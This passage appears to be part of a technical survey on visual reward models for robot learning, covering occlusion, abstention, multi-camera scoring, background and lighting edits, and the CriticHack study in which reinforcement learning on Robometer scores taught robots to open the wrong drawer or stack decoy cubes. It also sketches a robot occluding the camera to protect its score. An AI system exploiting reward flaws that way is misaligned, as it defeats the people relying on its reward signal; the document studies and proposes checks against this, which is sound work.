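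RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark of real robot executions, includes a suite on visibility. Its annotators judged that 715 of the 1,117 videos show enough to assess the task, 374 show part of what is needed and 28 show too little. Liang and colleagues paired 347 of the videos that didn't show enough with a video of the same execution from a better camera. They tested whether each evaluator's score rose and fell with the task state, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls.

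The reduced view lowered macro-F1 for 24 of 26 evaluators, and by at least 0.04 for 15 of them. The score fell from 0.582 to 0.527 for Robometer, from 0.618 to 0.557 for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 0.570 to 0.441 for RynnValue-8B, a model that estimates the time left until completion. Some loss is unavoidable when evidence is missing. The measure records only the direction of each change, so it can't show whether a model became less certain or confidently gave the wrong answer.

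In one successful execution, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. The front camera recorded every step, but the wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and missed the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the execution a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. PRIMO-R1, a model trained to reason about progress in video, gave 1.00 and 0.33. One of the Robo-Dopamine models gave a higher final score from the wrist camera than from the front camera.

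Claude's low score is partly a reasonable response to the prompt, which told the VLMs to judge visible evidence and not to assume that later frames show more progress. But the attempt succeeded, and a reward of 0.04 is close to what the robot would get for never touching the bottle opener. If the wrist camera were the only one, training would discourage behaviour that had worked.

Twenty-two videos showed nothing of the task. When VLMs compared pairs of frames from these videos, six of the seven reported a rise for 55% to 99% of the changes. The prompt made them choose between "better" and "worse", so these answers are weak evidence that they invented progress. Guessing "better" was also right about 94% of the time, because only 12 of the 194 changes were falls. VLMs that scored the whole video could give two frames the same score, and they reported a rise for at most 7.2% of the changes.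 Giving equal scores is more sensible when the view is uninformative, although the direction test counts it as an error.

### Allowing a model to abstain

None of the interfaces that Liang and colleagues tested could report that the evidence was insufficient, because the specialised models always returned a score and the prompts required the VLMs to give one. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model such as Claude would abstain appropriately if the prompt allowed it.

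A simple calculation shows when abstaining is worthwhile. Suppose that, given what the camera shows, an attempt succeeded with probability p. A wrong verdict costs 1 and asking a person to check costs c. The better of the two verdicts is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so the model should abstain when

$$\min(p,\, 1-p) > c$$

Suppose a check by a person carries a loss of 0.1. If p is 0.6, a verdict has an expected loss of 0.4, so the model should request the check. If a clear view raises p to 0.97, the expected loss of a verdict falls to 0.03, and the model should give one. This rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, because a model that is 97% confident about a closed drawer will never request a check.

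Some newer models can signal uncertainty. Liang and colleagues describe ProgressLM, which estimates how far a scene has advanced relative to a reference demonstration and can label a question unanswerable. Its benchmark, Progress-Bench, has more than 3,000 items and tests this ability. However, the label flags a scene that doesn't match the demonstration, not a camera that misses the decisive event. WARP-RM predicts a probability distribution over progress, and RARM gives less weight to uncertain matches with a reference. According to Liang and colleagues, no published test compares either model's uncertainty with what the camera shows.

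Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, use disagreement between two estimates as a sign of doubt. The forward estimate Φ_F measures how far the current image has advanced from the starting image, and the backward estimate Φ_B measures how far it falls short of an image of the goal. Their average is Φ̄. An optional step gives each new estimate the weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\alpha\left(\frac{\Phi_B - \Phi_F}{\bar\Phi}\right)^2\right)$$

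where α sets how strongly disagreement counts. (The published formula also adds a small constant to Φ̄ to avoid dividing by zero.) When w is close to zero, the method ignores the new estimate and keeps the previous score.

Tan and colleagues designed this check for scenes unlike the training data, but in principle it could also detect some blocked views. From the low camera in front of the drawer, the starting, current and goal images all look the same. The current image shows no progress from the start, so Φ_F should be 0, and no distance left to the goal, so Φ_B should be 1. With α = 1, the weight is then e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, so the method would almost ignore the view. But it would still output the old score, so an engineer couldn't tell a blocked view from a robot that had stopped making progress.

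During training, keeping the old score could also encourage a robot with a score of 0.8 to protect that score by holding its arm in front of the camera. Treating an abstention as "not yet successful" would favour behaviour that leaves the outcome visible.

Any test of abstention also has to include clear views, because a model that always abstained would score perfectly on hidden outcomes. Ahmed and colleagues' training against "mirages", for example, also made the model refuse more images it could have judged.

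### Combining several cameras

If an engineer can add a camera, the model may not need to abstain. Tan and colleagues tested Robo-Dopamine's 8-billion-parameter model on 180 real executions of three tasks: stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. A third of the executions succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. The model classified 83.9% of them correctly with one view, the same as GPT-5, and 92.8% with several views, a net gain of 16 executions.

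Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to occlusion, for instance when a hand covers a block during stacking. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't separate executions with a blocked view from the rest. In RRM-Bench-1K, extra cameras raised GPT-6.1 Sol's macro-F1 by 0.086 on clips where all three views were sufficient, nearly as much as on the full set (0.092). A second camera can evidently help even when the first shows enough, perhaps because it makes distances or small movements easier to see.

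How a system combines the views also matters. The simplest way is to score each view separately and average the scores. *RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) does this with a CLIP-style reward and six fixed cameras around a simulated robot that picks up a cube. In one example, the six cameras' scores for the same moment differed substantially. In two example executions, the average changed more smoothly than the score from any single camera.

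A smoother reward isn't necessarily more accurate. In the error equation above, averaging removes the spread between cameras but leaves the error of the average. The training results don't show whether using six cameras helped. Ateş and colleagues compared one camera with six using a single prompt for the whole task, and neither version learned it. The version that succeeded used six cameras and a separate prompt for each stage.

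Averaging also dilutes good evidence. Suppose one cube is either on top of another or behind it, each with probability one half. The two arrangements look the same from five cameras, so those images each score 0.5. The sixth camera's image shows the difference and scores 1 if the cube is on top or 0 if it is behind. The average is then about 0.58 or 0.42. A system that compared the images before scoring them could rely on the sixth and give the correct score.

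AnyviewMeter processes the images from both cameras together. Robometer's network normally reads its input in order, so the first image of each moment can't draw on the second. Tu and colleagues changed this so that images from the same moment can draw on each other, but not on later moments. They paired each test camera with the fixed reference camera. For PushCube at far angles, the error was 0.1633 with the fine-tuned single-view model, 0.1111 when they averaged its scores from both cameras, and 0.0430 with joint processing. Across all four tasks and all camera groups, the error was 41% to 69% lower with joint processing than with averaging.

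Most of this improvement comes from processing the views together, not from the camera positions. On PickCube at far angles, averaging gave an error of 0.1014, while joint processing gave 0.0371 without the camera positions and 0.0335 with them. Each figure comes from a single training run. The fixed second camera also made the test easier than one in a real room where the arm might block both views.

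Tu and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of a real robot arm from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Averaging the two views gave an error of 0.103, hardly better than the 0.104 from the fixed camera alone, while processing them jointly gave 0.081. The labels in this test came from elapsed time and the demonstrations contained no failures, so the lower error doesn't show that the method detects failures better.

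Models without special training don't always do better when they process the views jointly. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments, seeing three views together raised its macro-F1 from 0.635 to 0.727, which was 0.048 higher than a majority vote over separate views. But when the task was to score whole videos, the vote beat joint input for all four VLMs that Liang and colleagues compared. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one image, gained nothing from the extra cameras.

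The four Robo-Dopamine models and SOLE-R1, which have separate inputs for different cameras, all did better with a poor view in the primary position and the other two cameras added than with a sufficient view alone. The gain for Robo-Dopamine is probably somewhat inflated, because the single-view test filled all three of its camera inputs with the same picture.

### Hidden geometry and hidden force

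An extra camera can see the cup in the drawer because the front panel blocks light from the cup in only some directions. With the low camera alone, the minimum error is the variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A camera above the drawer shows whether the cup is there, which reduces this error to zero.

Extra cameras don't help with the three grips on the rigid ceramic part, which look the same from every side. The force isn't hidden behind an object, so another camera angle can't reveal it.

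If the gripper has soft pads, a new camera can help by viewing them from the side. When a pad compresses by 0.4 millimetres, the full change is visible from that angle, but almost none of it is visible to a camera looking along the direction of compression. This may be one reason force readouts on V-JEPA features worked better with a camera on the gripper than with one on the person's head.

With rigid fingers, the extra cameras can even create false confidence. The part in the 80-newton grip has started to crack, but it looks intact from every camera, so the scores can agree perfectly. Robo-Dopamine's consistency check would also miss the crack. The image differs from the start and matches the goal, so both estimates should be close to 1 and the new score would receive full weight.

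## Replacing backgrounds and editing scenes

Moving the camera changes the whole picture, whereas replacing only the background or editing a single object can show whether a score depends on that part of the scene.

Suppose a laboratory filmed 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures on a blue mat, and everything else on a grey one. Perhaps the more skilled operator worked at the blue table. A score that depends only on the mat, 1 for blue and 0 for grey, does well on these recordings. On other recordings, its accuracy depends on which mats go with which outcomes:

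| Mats | Successes on blue | Failures on blue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original recordings | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Assigned at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% |

These figures assume equal numbers of successes and failures. Testing on held-out original recordings wouldn't expose the problem, because the mats would predict success in them too.

A model can also rely partly on a shortcut without losing accuracy. Suppose it adds 0.6 to its score if the cup is in the right place and 0.4 if the mat is blue. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every attempt correctly on either mat. But a success on the grey mat scores only 0.6, so a monitor that accepts scores above 0.8 would reject it. Comparing scores for the same attempt on both mats reveals the difference of 0.4.

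### Changing the background, then the outcome

A fair test checks two things: the score should stay the same when the researcher changes only the background, and it should change when the researcher changes only the outcome. Let B be the average size of the change in score when only the background changes, and O the average amount by which a success outscores a failure against the same background.

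| What the score depends on | B | O |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outcome | 0 | 1 |
| Only the mat | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the outcome, 0.4 for the mat | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Nothing (always 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

On the first side alone, the last model does as well as the ideal one.

The second side needs failures that otherwise look like the successes. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to match videos of robots with written instructions. The model could solve part of this task by checking whether the objects in the instruction appeared in the scene. They therefore built 19 test cases, each with several videos that start from the same arrangement of objects. The robot grasps a different object in each video, and only one grasp follows the instruction.

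A version that encoded the video and the sentence separately and compared them by cosine similarity, as CLIP does, scored the correct video above all the others in 60% of cases. Combining them before scoring raised this to 80%, and adding a training term that favours rising scores during a success raised it to 88%, the best result.

### New textures for a simulated humanoid

An early example of the first side, from 2023, was meant to improve a reward rather than test one. Rocamonde and colleagues used VLM-RM, their CLIP-based reward, to teach the simulated humanoid to kneel in three versions of the scene. They gave the robot and its surroundings more realistic colours, then replaced the camera that followed the robot with a fixed one angled slightly downwards.

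| Textures | Camera | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Modified | Original | 91% |
| Modified | Modified | 100% |

Rocamonde and colleagues recoloured the robot and the background, which raised the success rate for kneeling by 55 percentage points, even though colour has no effect on how a body kneels. Adding a new camera raised it by 9 more. They did not test the new camera with the original colours, so its effect there is unknown. Because they recoloured the robot and the background together, it is also unclear which of the two mattered.

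These percentages compare trained policies, not scores for the same pose. A small flaw in the reward can have a large effect over a whole training run, so the 55-point difference doesn't measure how much the scores changed.

MountainCar, a simpler standard task in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, gave a similar result. With the default plain drawing, the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but gave poor guidance elsewhere, and no policy learned the task. After Rocamonde and colleagues added textures to the hill and the car, policies succeeded every time at most settings. The researchers suspect that realistic scenes work better because they resemble CLIP's training images.

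### Goal-baseline regularisation

VLM-RM's optional correction, goal-baseline regularisation, uses a neutral sentence to reduce the influence of irrelevant details. A short derivation shows which details it removes. As before, g, b and e are the embeddings of the goal sentence, the neutral sentence and the image. Let p be the point closest to e on the line through b and g, and let q = e − p be the remainder. The vector inside the corrected reward is then

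$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha)e - g = (p-g) + (1-\alpha)\,q$$

The vector p − g runs along the line, and q is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p-g\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2\lVert q\rVert^2$$

The first penalty measures how far the image is from the goal along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". The second covers everything else in the picture. Setting α to 0.5 cuts the second penalty to a quarter, and setting α to 1 removes that penalty.

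For example, suppose the squared distance between the two sentences is 0.2, and ‖q‖² is 1.3 in a plain room and 1.5 in a cluttered one. Suppose also that a kneeling robot's image projects exactly onto g, and a standing robot's onto b.

| Image | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, plain room | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Kneeling, cluttered room | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Standing, plain room | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

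Without the correction, kneeling in the cluttered room scores no higher than standing in the plain one. With α = 0.5, kneeling scores higher in either room.

The correction helps only if the clutter shifts the embedding at right angles to the line. Church pews in the background might shift it towards "kneeling", and no value of α would remove that part of the shift. The line may also miss part of the real difference between kneeling and standing, which a high α would then discard. This may be why Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1.

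On the kneeling task, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels for all four sizes of CLIP, and it helped the smaller models most. It made little difference on the pole-balancing task. In MountainCar, it improved the reward when the scene had textures, but it didn't fix the reward when the scene was drawn plainly. None of these experiments swapped backgrounds while keeping the robot's pose the same, so they don't directly test whether the correction makes the score steadier when the background changes.

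### Darkness, noise and lighting

Alakuijala and colleagues altered the image more harshly, lowering the brightness of a simulated scene from 0.3 to 0.01 and adding random noise to every pixel. They then trained policies on six tasks, using Video-Language Critic's scores as the reward. Learning suffered somewhat on two tasks and was unaffected on the other four. The policies received object positions instead of images, so these changes could affect them only through the reward.

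Two features of the training may have masked changes in the model's score. The policies also received a reward for completing the task, weighted 50 times as heavily as the model's score. Alakuijala and colleagues then subtracted the first frame's score from all later ones. If darkness lowers every score in an attempt by 0.2, subtraction removes the effect. This is a useful precaution in training, but it limits the experiment to detecting shifts that vary during an attempt.

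Li and colleagues, who developed DiTaR, measured how strong lighting changes affect the reward itself. Their results also include two rewards based on video prediction: VIPER, which favours videos to which a prediction model assigns high probability, and Diffusion Reward, which uses a video generator's uncertainty. The table compares the effect of lighting, which should be small, with the effect of locally shuffling the frames, which should lower the reward.

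| Reward | Lighting, Meta-World | Shuffling, Meta-World | Lighting, real robot | Shuffling, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | 19.4% | −22.2% | 1.6% | −3.2% |
| ReWiND | 30.1% | +0.1% | 10.2% | +0.2% |
| VIPER | 49.7% | −10.2% | 29.5% | −10.0% |
| Diffusion Reward | 39.3% | −0.6% | 21.0% | +0.1% |

The lighting columns, like the earlier camera figures, show only the size of the change. For every reward except DiTaR, changing the lighting had a larger effect than shuffling the order of events. On real videos, VIPER responded more strongly to shuffling than DiTaR did, but it responded about three times as strongly to the lighting.

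Shuffling is only a substitute for the second side of the test, because the shuffled video still contains every frame of a successful attempt. A reward could respond to the strange order without responding to a cup in the wrong place.

### Edits that keep or reverse the label

In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a reward model using edited images from successful recordings, which came from two simulators and a collection of real robot data. Some edits change the background, hide part of the view, add objects or recolour something irrelevant, without changing the outcome. Others turn the success into a failure by showing the wrong object, an empty gripper or a gripper that hasn't let go.

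Frame i of a recording with T frames is labelled with its progress, g = i/(T − 1). A harmless edit keeps this label, and a harmful edit changes it to −g. For example, a frame three quarters of the way through the recording is still labelled 0.75 if its background is replaced, but −0.75 if it is edited to show an empty gripper.

The model compares two frames and predicts the change between them on a scale from −100 to 100. For the original frame and its copy with a new background, the correct answer is 0. If the second frame shows the empty gripper, the label falls by 1.5. The largest possible fall is 1.75, because the lowest label is −1, so the correct answer is −100 × 1.5/1.75, or about −86. Training on both kinds of pair teaches the model to ignore the new background and respond to the empty gripper. It also makes traces of editing harder to use as a shortcut, since they appear in both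 kinds of pair, although the two edits may leave different traces.

In the tests, the new model's rank correlation between predicted and correct order was 0.906 for harmless edits and 0.985 for harmful ones. An earlier Robo-Dopamine model scored 0.939 and 0.951, so the new model was better on harmful edits but worse on harmless ones, though the two models also differ in other ways.

Adding images of earlier moments raised the new model's result on harmless edits to 0.958. But in this test, the extra images came from the unedited recording, so they showed the original background and how the successful attempt had progressed. On a working robot, they would come from the current attempt.

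Xu and colleagues combine all the harmless edits in one figure, so the effect of backgrounds alone isn't clear. Their measure also covers only the order of the scores, so it would miss a background that lowered every score in a video by 0.3.

### Indirect evidence from robot policies

Studies of robot policies also include many background tests. Some of these policies build on the same kinds of VLM as reward models, but they output movements instead of scores and usually learn by imitation. Their failures are therefore only indirect evidence about rewards.

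The closest parallel to the reversed mats is an experiment with camera positions. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on one group of tasks filmed only from the left and another filmed only from the right, then swapped the views. The policy never completed the instructed task, and it instead performed a task linked to the current view at a rate of 0.73. After training designed to separate the task from the scene's appearance, the success rate rose to 0.58 and the rate of these substitutions fell to 0.05.

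Kim and colleagues compared several policies under standard visual changes. New backgrounds lowered success by 62 percentage points for WorldVLA but by only 1.7 for OpenVLA-OFT. Image noise, however, lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 45 points. A model that passes a background test may still be sensitive to other irrelevant changes.

Backgrounds near the object seem to matter most. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, 2025) changed the surroundings of a real robot by hand and ran each policy 50 times per condition. A new backdrop behind the table had little effect on three of the four ordinary policies. Coloured papers on the table typically lowered success by 10 to 15 percentage points, and a patterned tablecloth lowered it by another 5 to 15. With 50 runs, the margin of error on a success rate can reach 14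 points, so the repeated pattern is better evidence than any single drop. This suggests that a test replacing only the distant wall could miss a shortcut based on the mat.

Their own system kept its success rate at 80% or more by using a VLM to find the relevant objects and masking everything else. A reward model could use the same method, but the mask might also remove evidence of failure, such as nuts spilled beside a plate.

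Sensitivity to backgrounds seems to predict failures. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) compares 13 training configurations of a robot policy. The more the policy's actions changed when only the background changed, the less often it succeeded on new backgrounds, with a correlation of −0.974. A comparable study of reward models would check whether B predicts wrong scores on new backgrounds.

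### What else an edit changes

Editing an image can change more than the intended content. A pasted background can leave a halo around the gripper, remove a shadow or create a combination of objects that wasn't in the model's training data. Any of these could change the score even if the model doesn't use the background to judge success.

Two 2026 studies of general VLMs show that how researchers alter an image can affect their results. The first, *VC-OPD* (Feng, 2026), trained a small model with help from a larger one. The larger model rates how likely each word of an answer is, once with the original image and once with a damaged copy. Words that become much less likely with the damaged copy count for more in training, because they probably depend on the image.

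Average accuracy was 46.6% when training used no damaged copies. It rose to 48.9% with 60% of the image hidden in patches, 48.5% with blurring, and 47.9% with objects erased, but fell to 44.4% with an unrelated image. Feng suggests that replacing the original context with unrelated evidence makes a poor comparison. An unrelated photograph removes the right evidence and adds wrong evidence, and a pasted background could do both too.

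The second study, *Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains a VLM to be less sure of its answers when it can't use the image. Xiao and colleagues compared four ways of taking the image away, scoring each on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't there. A black image gave a score of 84.7, a blurred one 85.6 and a shuffled one 85.9. Keeping the real image but blocking the language model's attention to it gave 86.9. They think the damaged images led to lower scores because they are unlike the model's normal input.

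The differences are small, and both studies measured performance after training, not shifts in a score. They don't show how much an artefact would change a robot's reward, but they are a good reason to include controls.

One such control is a sham edit, in which the researcher cuts out the background and pastes it back in with the same software. If the score changes, the editing process is responsible. Using several new backgrounds also helps, because any one may contain something unusual. Suppose an attempt scores 0.90 originally, 0.80 after the sham edit, and 0.78, 0.76, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.50 on five new backgrounds. Most of the drop on the first four comes from the editing. The fifth score is 0.30 below the sham score, so the researcher should look at what that background contains and try others like it.

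*RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark for robot policies, provides five replacement backgrounds for each scene and leaves the foreground objects unchanged. It also swaps the background's red and blue channels at four strengths. If a reward model's score drifts further as the swap gets stronger, the model is probably sensitive to colour. If the score jumps at the weakest setting and then stays level, the model is more likely reacting to the edit itself.

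Re-rendering a scene in a simulator avoids cut-and-paste artefacts, because the simulator can replay exactly the same movements on another mat with correct shadows. But the MountainCar result shows that a simulated scene can be too unfamiliar for CLIP, so a steady score in simulation may not carry over to a real kitchen.

Filming again with a real mat gives natural images, but no two attempts are identical. The researcher also has to film repeats on the original mat to see how much scores vary without any change. If scores on the same mat have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the averages of 50 attempts on each mat has a standard error of 0.02. That is small enough to show a shift of 0.1 clearly, but not one of 0.02.

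Replacing the background should sometimes change the score. A change from gravel to ice alters a walking robot's task because the robot is more likely to slip, and a wet mat can make a cup slide. Before treating a change in score as an error, the researcher has to establish that the new surface would not have changed the outcome.

The second side of the test also covers only outcomes that a camera can record. The rigid ceramic part looks the same in a photograph whether it is gripped at 20 newtons or at 80, so O is zero for every model that is given only the photograph.

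## Training robots on visual rewards

A background test uses a fixed set of recordings, but a policy in training can find a rare case that the reward model overrates and repeat it. Suppose a reward model scores 99 of 100 attempts correctly but gives the other a 1 instead of a 0. In that attempt, the robot's arm hides a cup that is still on the table. The model's average error is 0.01. If training then teaches the robot to hide the cup every time, the average error rises to 1.

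An engineer who checked the true success rate would notice that failure at once. *CriticHack*, from October 2026, describes a failure that is harder to notice because the success rate rises while it occurs.

### The wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up open by at least 54 millimetres. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer has moved more than 20 millimetres further out. These labels come from the simulator, so they don't depend on any reward model.

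The initial policy had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's end-of-attempt estimate of whether the robot had succeeded. In others, it was true completion, meaning how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

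| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs. With true completion as the reward, the change in wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error, so the task and the learning algorithm can't explain the increase with Robometer. The developers' recipe adds up progress scores and stops counting once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment, 89% of wrong-drawer failures reached that threshold, but only 73% of successes did.

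The wrong-drawer rate excludes successes in which the robot also opened the upper drawer. When those are included, the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 points with true completion.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a different initial policy and cabinet position, and compared each attempt before and after Robometer training. Over five runs, among attempts that had first failed in ways other than choosing the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Robometer training taught the robot to open drawers, but it often opened the wrong one.

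The effect carried over to a physical arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training. Each condition had 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The last two wrong-drawer rates differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. The size of the effect on the physical robot is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

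### How a good AUROC hid the problem

On the initial policy's 512 attempts, Robometer was barely better than guessing at separating successes from wrong-drawer failures, with an AUROC of 0.539. It had looked suitable for this task because its AUROC for separating successes from all failures was 0.850.

Both figures can be true because an AUROC averages over all pairs of one success and one failure, and these pairs fall into two groups, depending on the kind of failure. Let n_W and n_N be the numbers of wrong-drawer failures and other failures, and A_W and A_N the AUROCs of successes against each kind. The overall AUROC is then the weighted average

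$$A = \frac{n_W A_W + n_N A_N}{n_W + n_N}$$

Of the 424 failures, 72 (a share of 0.17) were wrong-drawer failures. Most of the other 352 made little progress, and Robometer separated this group from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. Weighting each group's AUROC by its share of the failures gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.83 × 0.914, or about 0.76. When most failures in a test set are obvious, overall AUROC is a poor measure of how well a model detects failures that look like successes.

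The researchers also scored the same videos with different instructions. Robometer's scores fell to almost zero for "pick up the cup", so it does respond to the kind of task. For "open the top drawer", however, it gave an average score of 0.747 to attempts that had opened the middle drawer and only 0.602 to those that had opened the top one. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin. The drawers are clearly visible in the videos, so both models had the information they needed but didn't use it.

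### Which outcomes grow

Elementary probability gives a rule for which failures training will make more common. Let π₀ be the initial policy and r(τ) the score of an attempt τ. Suppose training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a large β makes any departure from the initial policy costly. Now define a new distribution over attempts, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

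$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving this for r and substituting the result turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_β). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π_β. The best policy is therefore π_β, the initial policy with each attempt reweighted by e^{r/β}.

For weak optimisation, β is large and e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β. If an outcome c has probability p₀(c) and mean score r̄_c at the start, and the mean score of all attempts is r̄, its new probability is

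$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

An outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. The table's last column applies the formula with 1/β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score | Difference from 0.32 | New share |
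|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 19.9% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 64.0% |

Successes score slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but training makes both more common and other failures rarer. A reward model can therefore rank the right drawer above the wrong one on average and still train a robot to open the wrong one more often than before.

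With strong optimisation, e^{r/β} rises so steeply that only the highest scores matter. In the study with the second initial policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures. The researchers also tried a simpler form of training that only chooses among 24 fixed random inputs to the policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. In another, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14 to 53 out of 64, and successes fell from 10 to 4. This is the familiar kind of reward hacking, which a falling success rate would reveal.

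The formula is only approximate for the main experiment, because training limited the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty. Reweighting also can't produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed. When the researchers reweighted the initial attempts to match the increase in Robometer's score, the formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures. Over eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

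### Predicting wrong stacks

Making the prediction before training is a stronger test. In a second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube is nearby. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked each cube half the time, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. Training could therefore make the robot favour one position. Wrong stacks would then mainly replace correct stacks rather than failures to stack, so the relevant comparison for this task is between wrong and correct stacks.

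Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the robot took the cube from the second position, whichever of two similar red cubes was there. When the decoy was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common in this arrangement but not in two others.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
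|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Training on true success eliminated wrong stacks in the first arrangement, so the increase came from Robometer's scores. In the second arrangement, the same reward model raised the success rate to 88%.

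Using the rule takes some knowledge of the policy. In the second arrangement, wrong stacks averaged about 0.52 and all attempts 0.34, so the comparison that worked for drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase. The researchers chose their comparison before these training runs, which makes the result more convincing, but another engineer might not know in advance which outcomes compete.

### A check before training and a repair

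*CriticHack* turns the rule into a check. An engineer runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes, scores every attempt and compares the mean score of the suspect failure with that of the attempts it competes with. This took 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run took 5,040. The check was right in all nine studies, seven of them before training. It also works with real video if a person labels the outcomes. In the physical robot's initial trials, wrong-drawer failures had a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials.

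The check works only if the engineer anticipates the failure and the initial policy produces it at least occasionally. It would miss a trick that the robot discovers only during training.

If the check predicts a problem, gentler training only delays it. With the second initial policy, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40.

The repair scores edited images, as in the counterfactual test of Robometer. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting place, renders the eight frames again and scores them with the same reward model, so the upper drawer never appears to move. On the initial policy's attempts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

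Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%.

Two controls show that the fix depends on putting the objects back. Rendering the frames again without moving anything did not solve the problem. Withholding reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre also failed, because the robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes. Training with that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

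The repair needs a simulator that can restore objects, and it erases evidence of side effects. If the robot knocked over a vase while opening the correct drawer, the program would put the vase back before scoring. Tasks where such damage matters would need a separate penalty.

### Hacked and uninformative rewards

Rewards can also fail by giving the robot too little to learn from. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this failure from reward hacking by comparing true success with perceived success, the highest progress score the reward model gives. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the reward is uninformative, because the robot never finds behaviour that the model scores as a clear improvement.

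SOLE-R1 is a reward model built on Qwen3-VL-8B. At each step it writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100. Schroeder and colleagues used it to train robots that began with random movements and received no demonstrations or true rewards. The robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks with SOLE-R1, compared with 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro.

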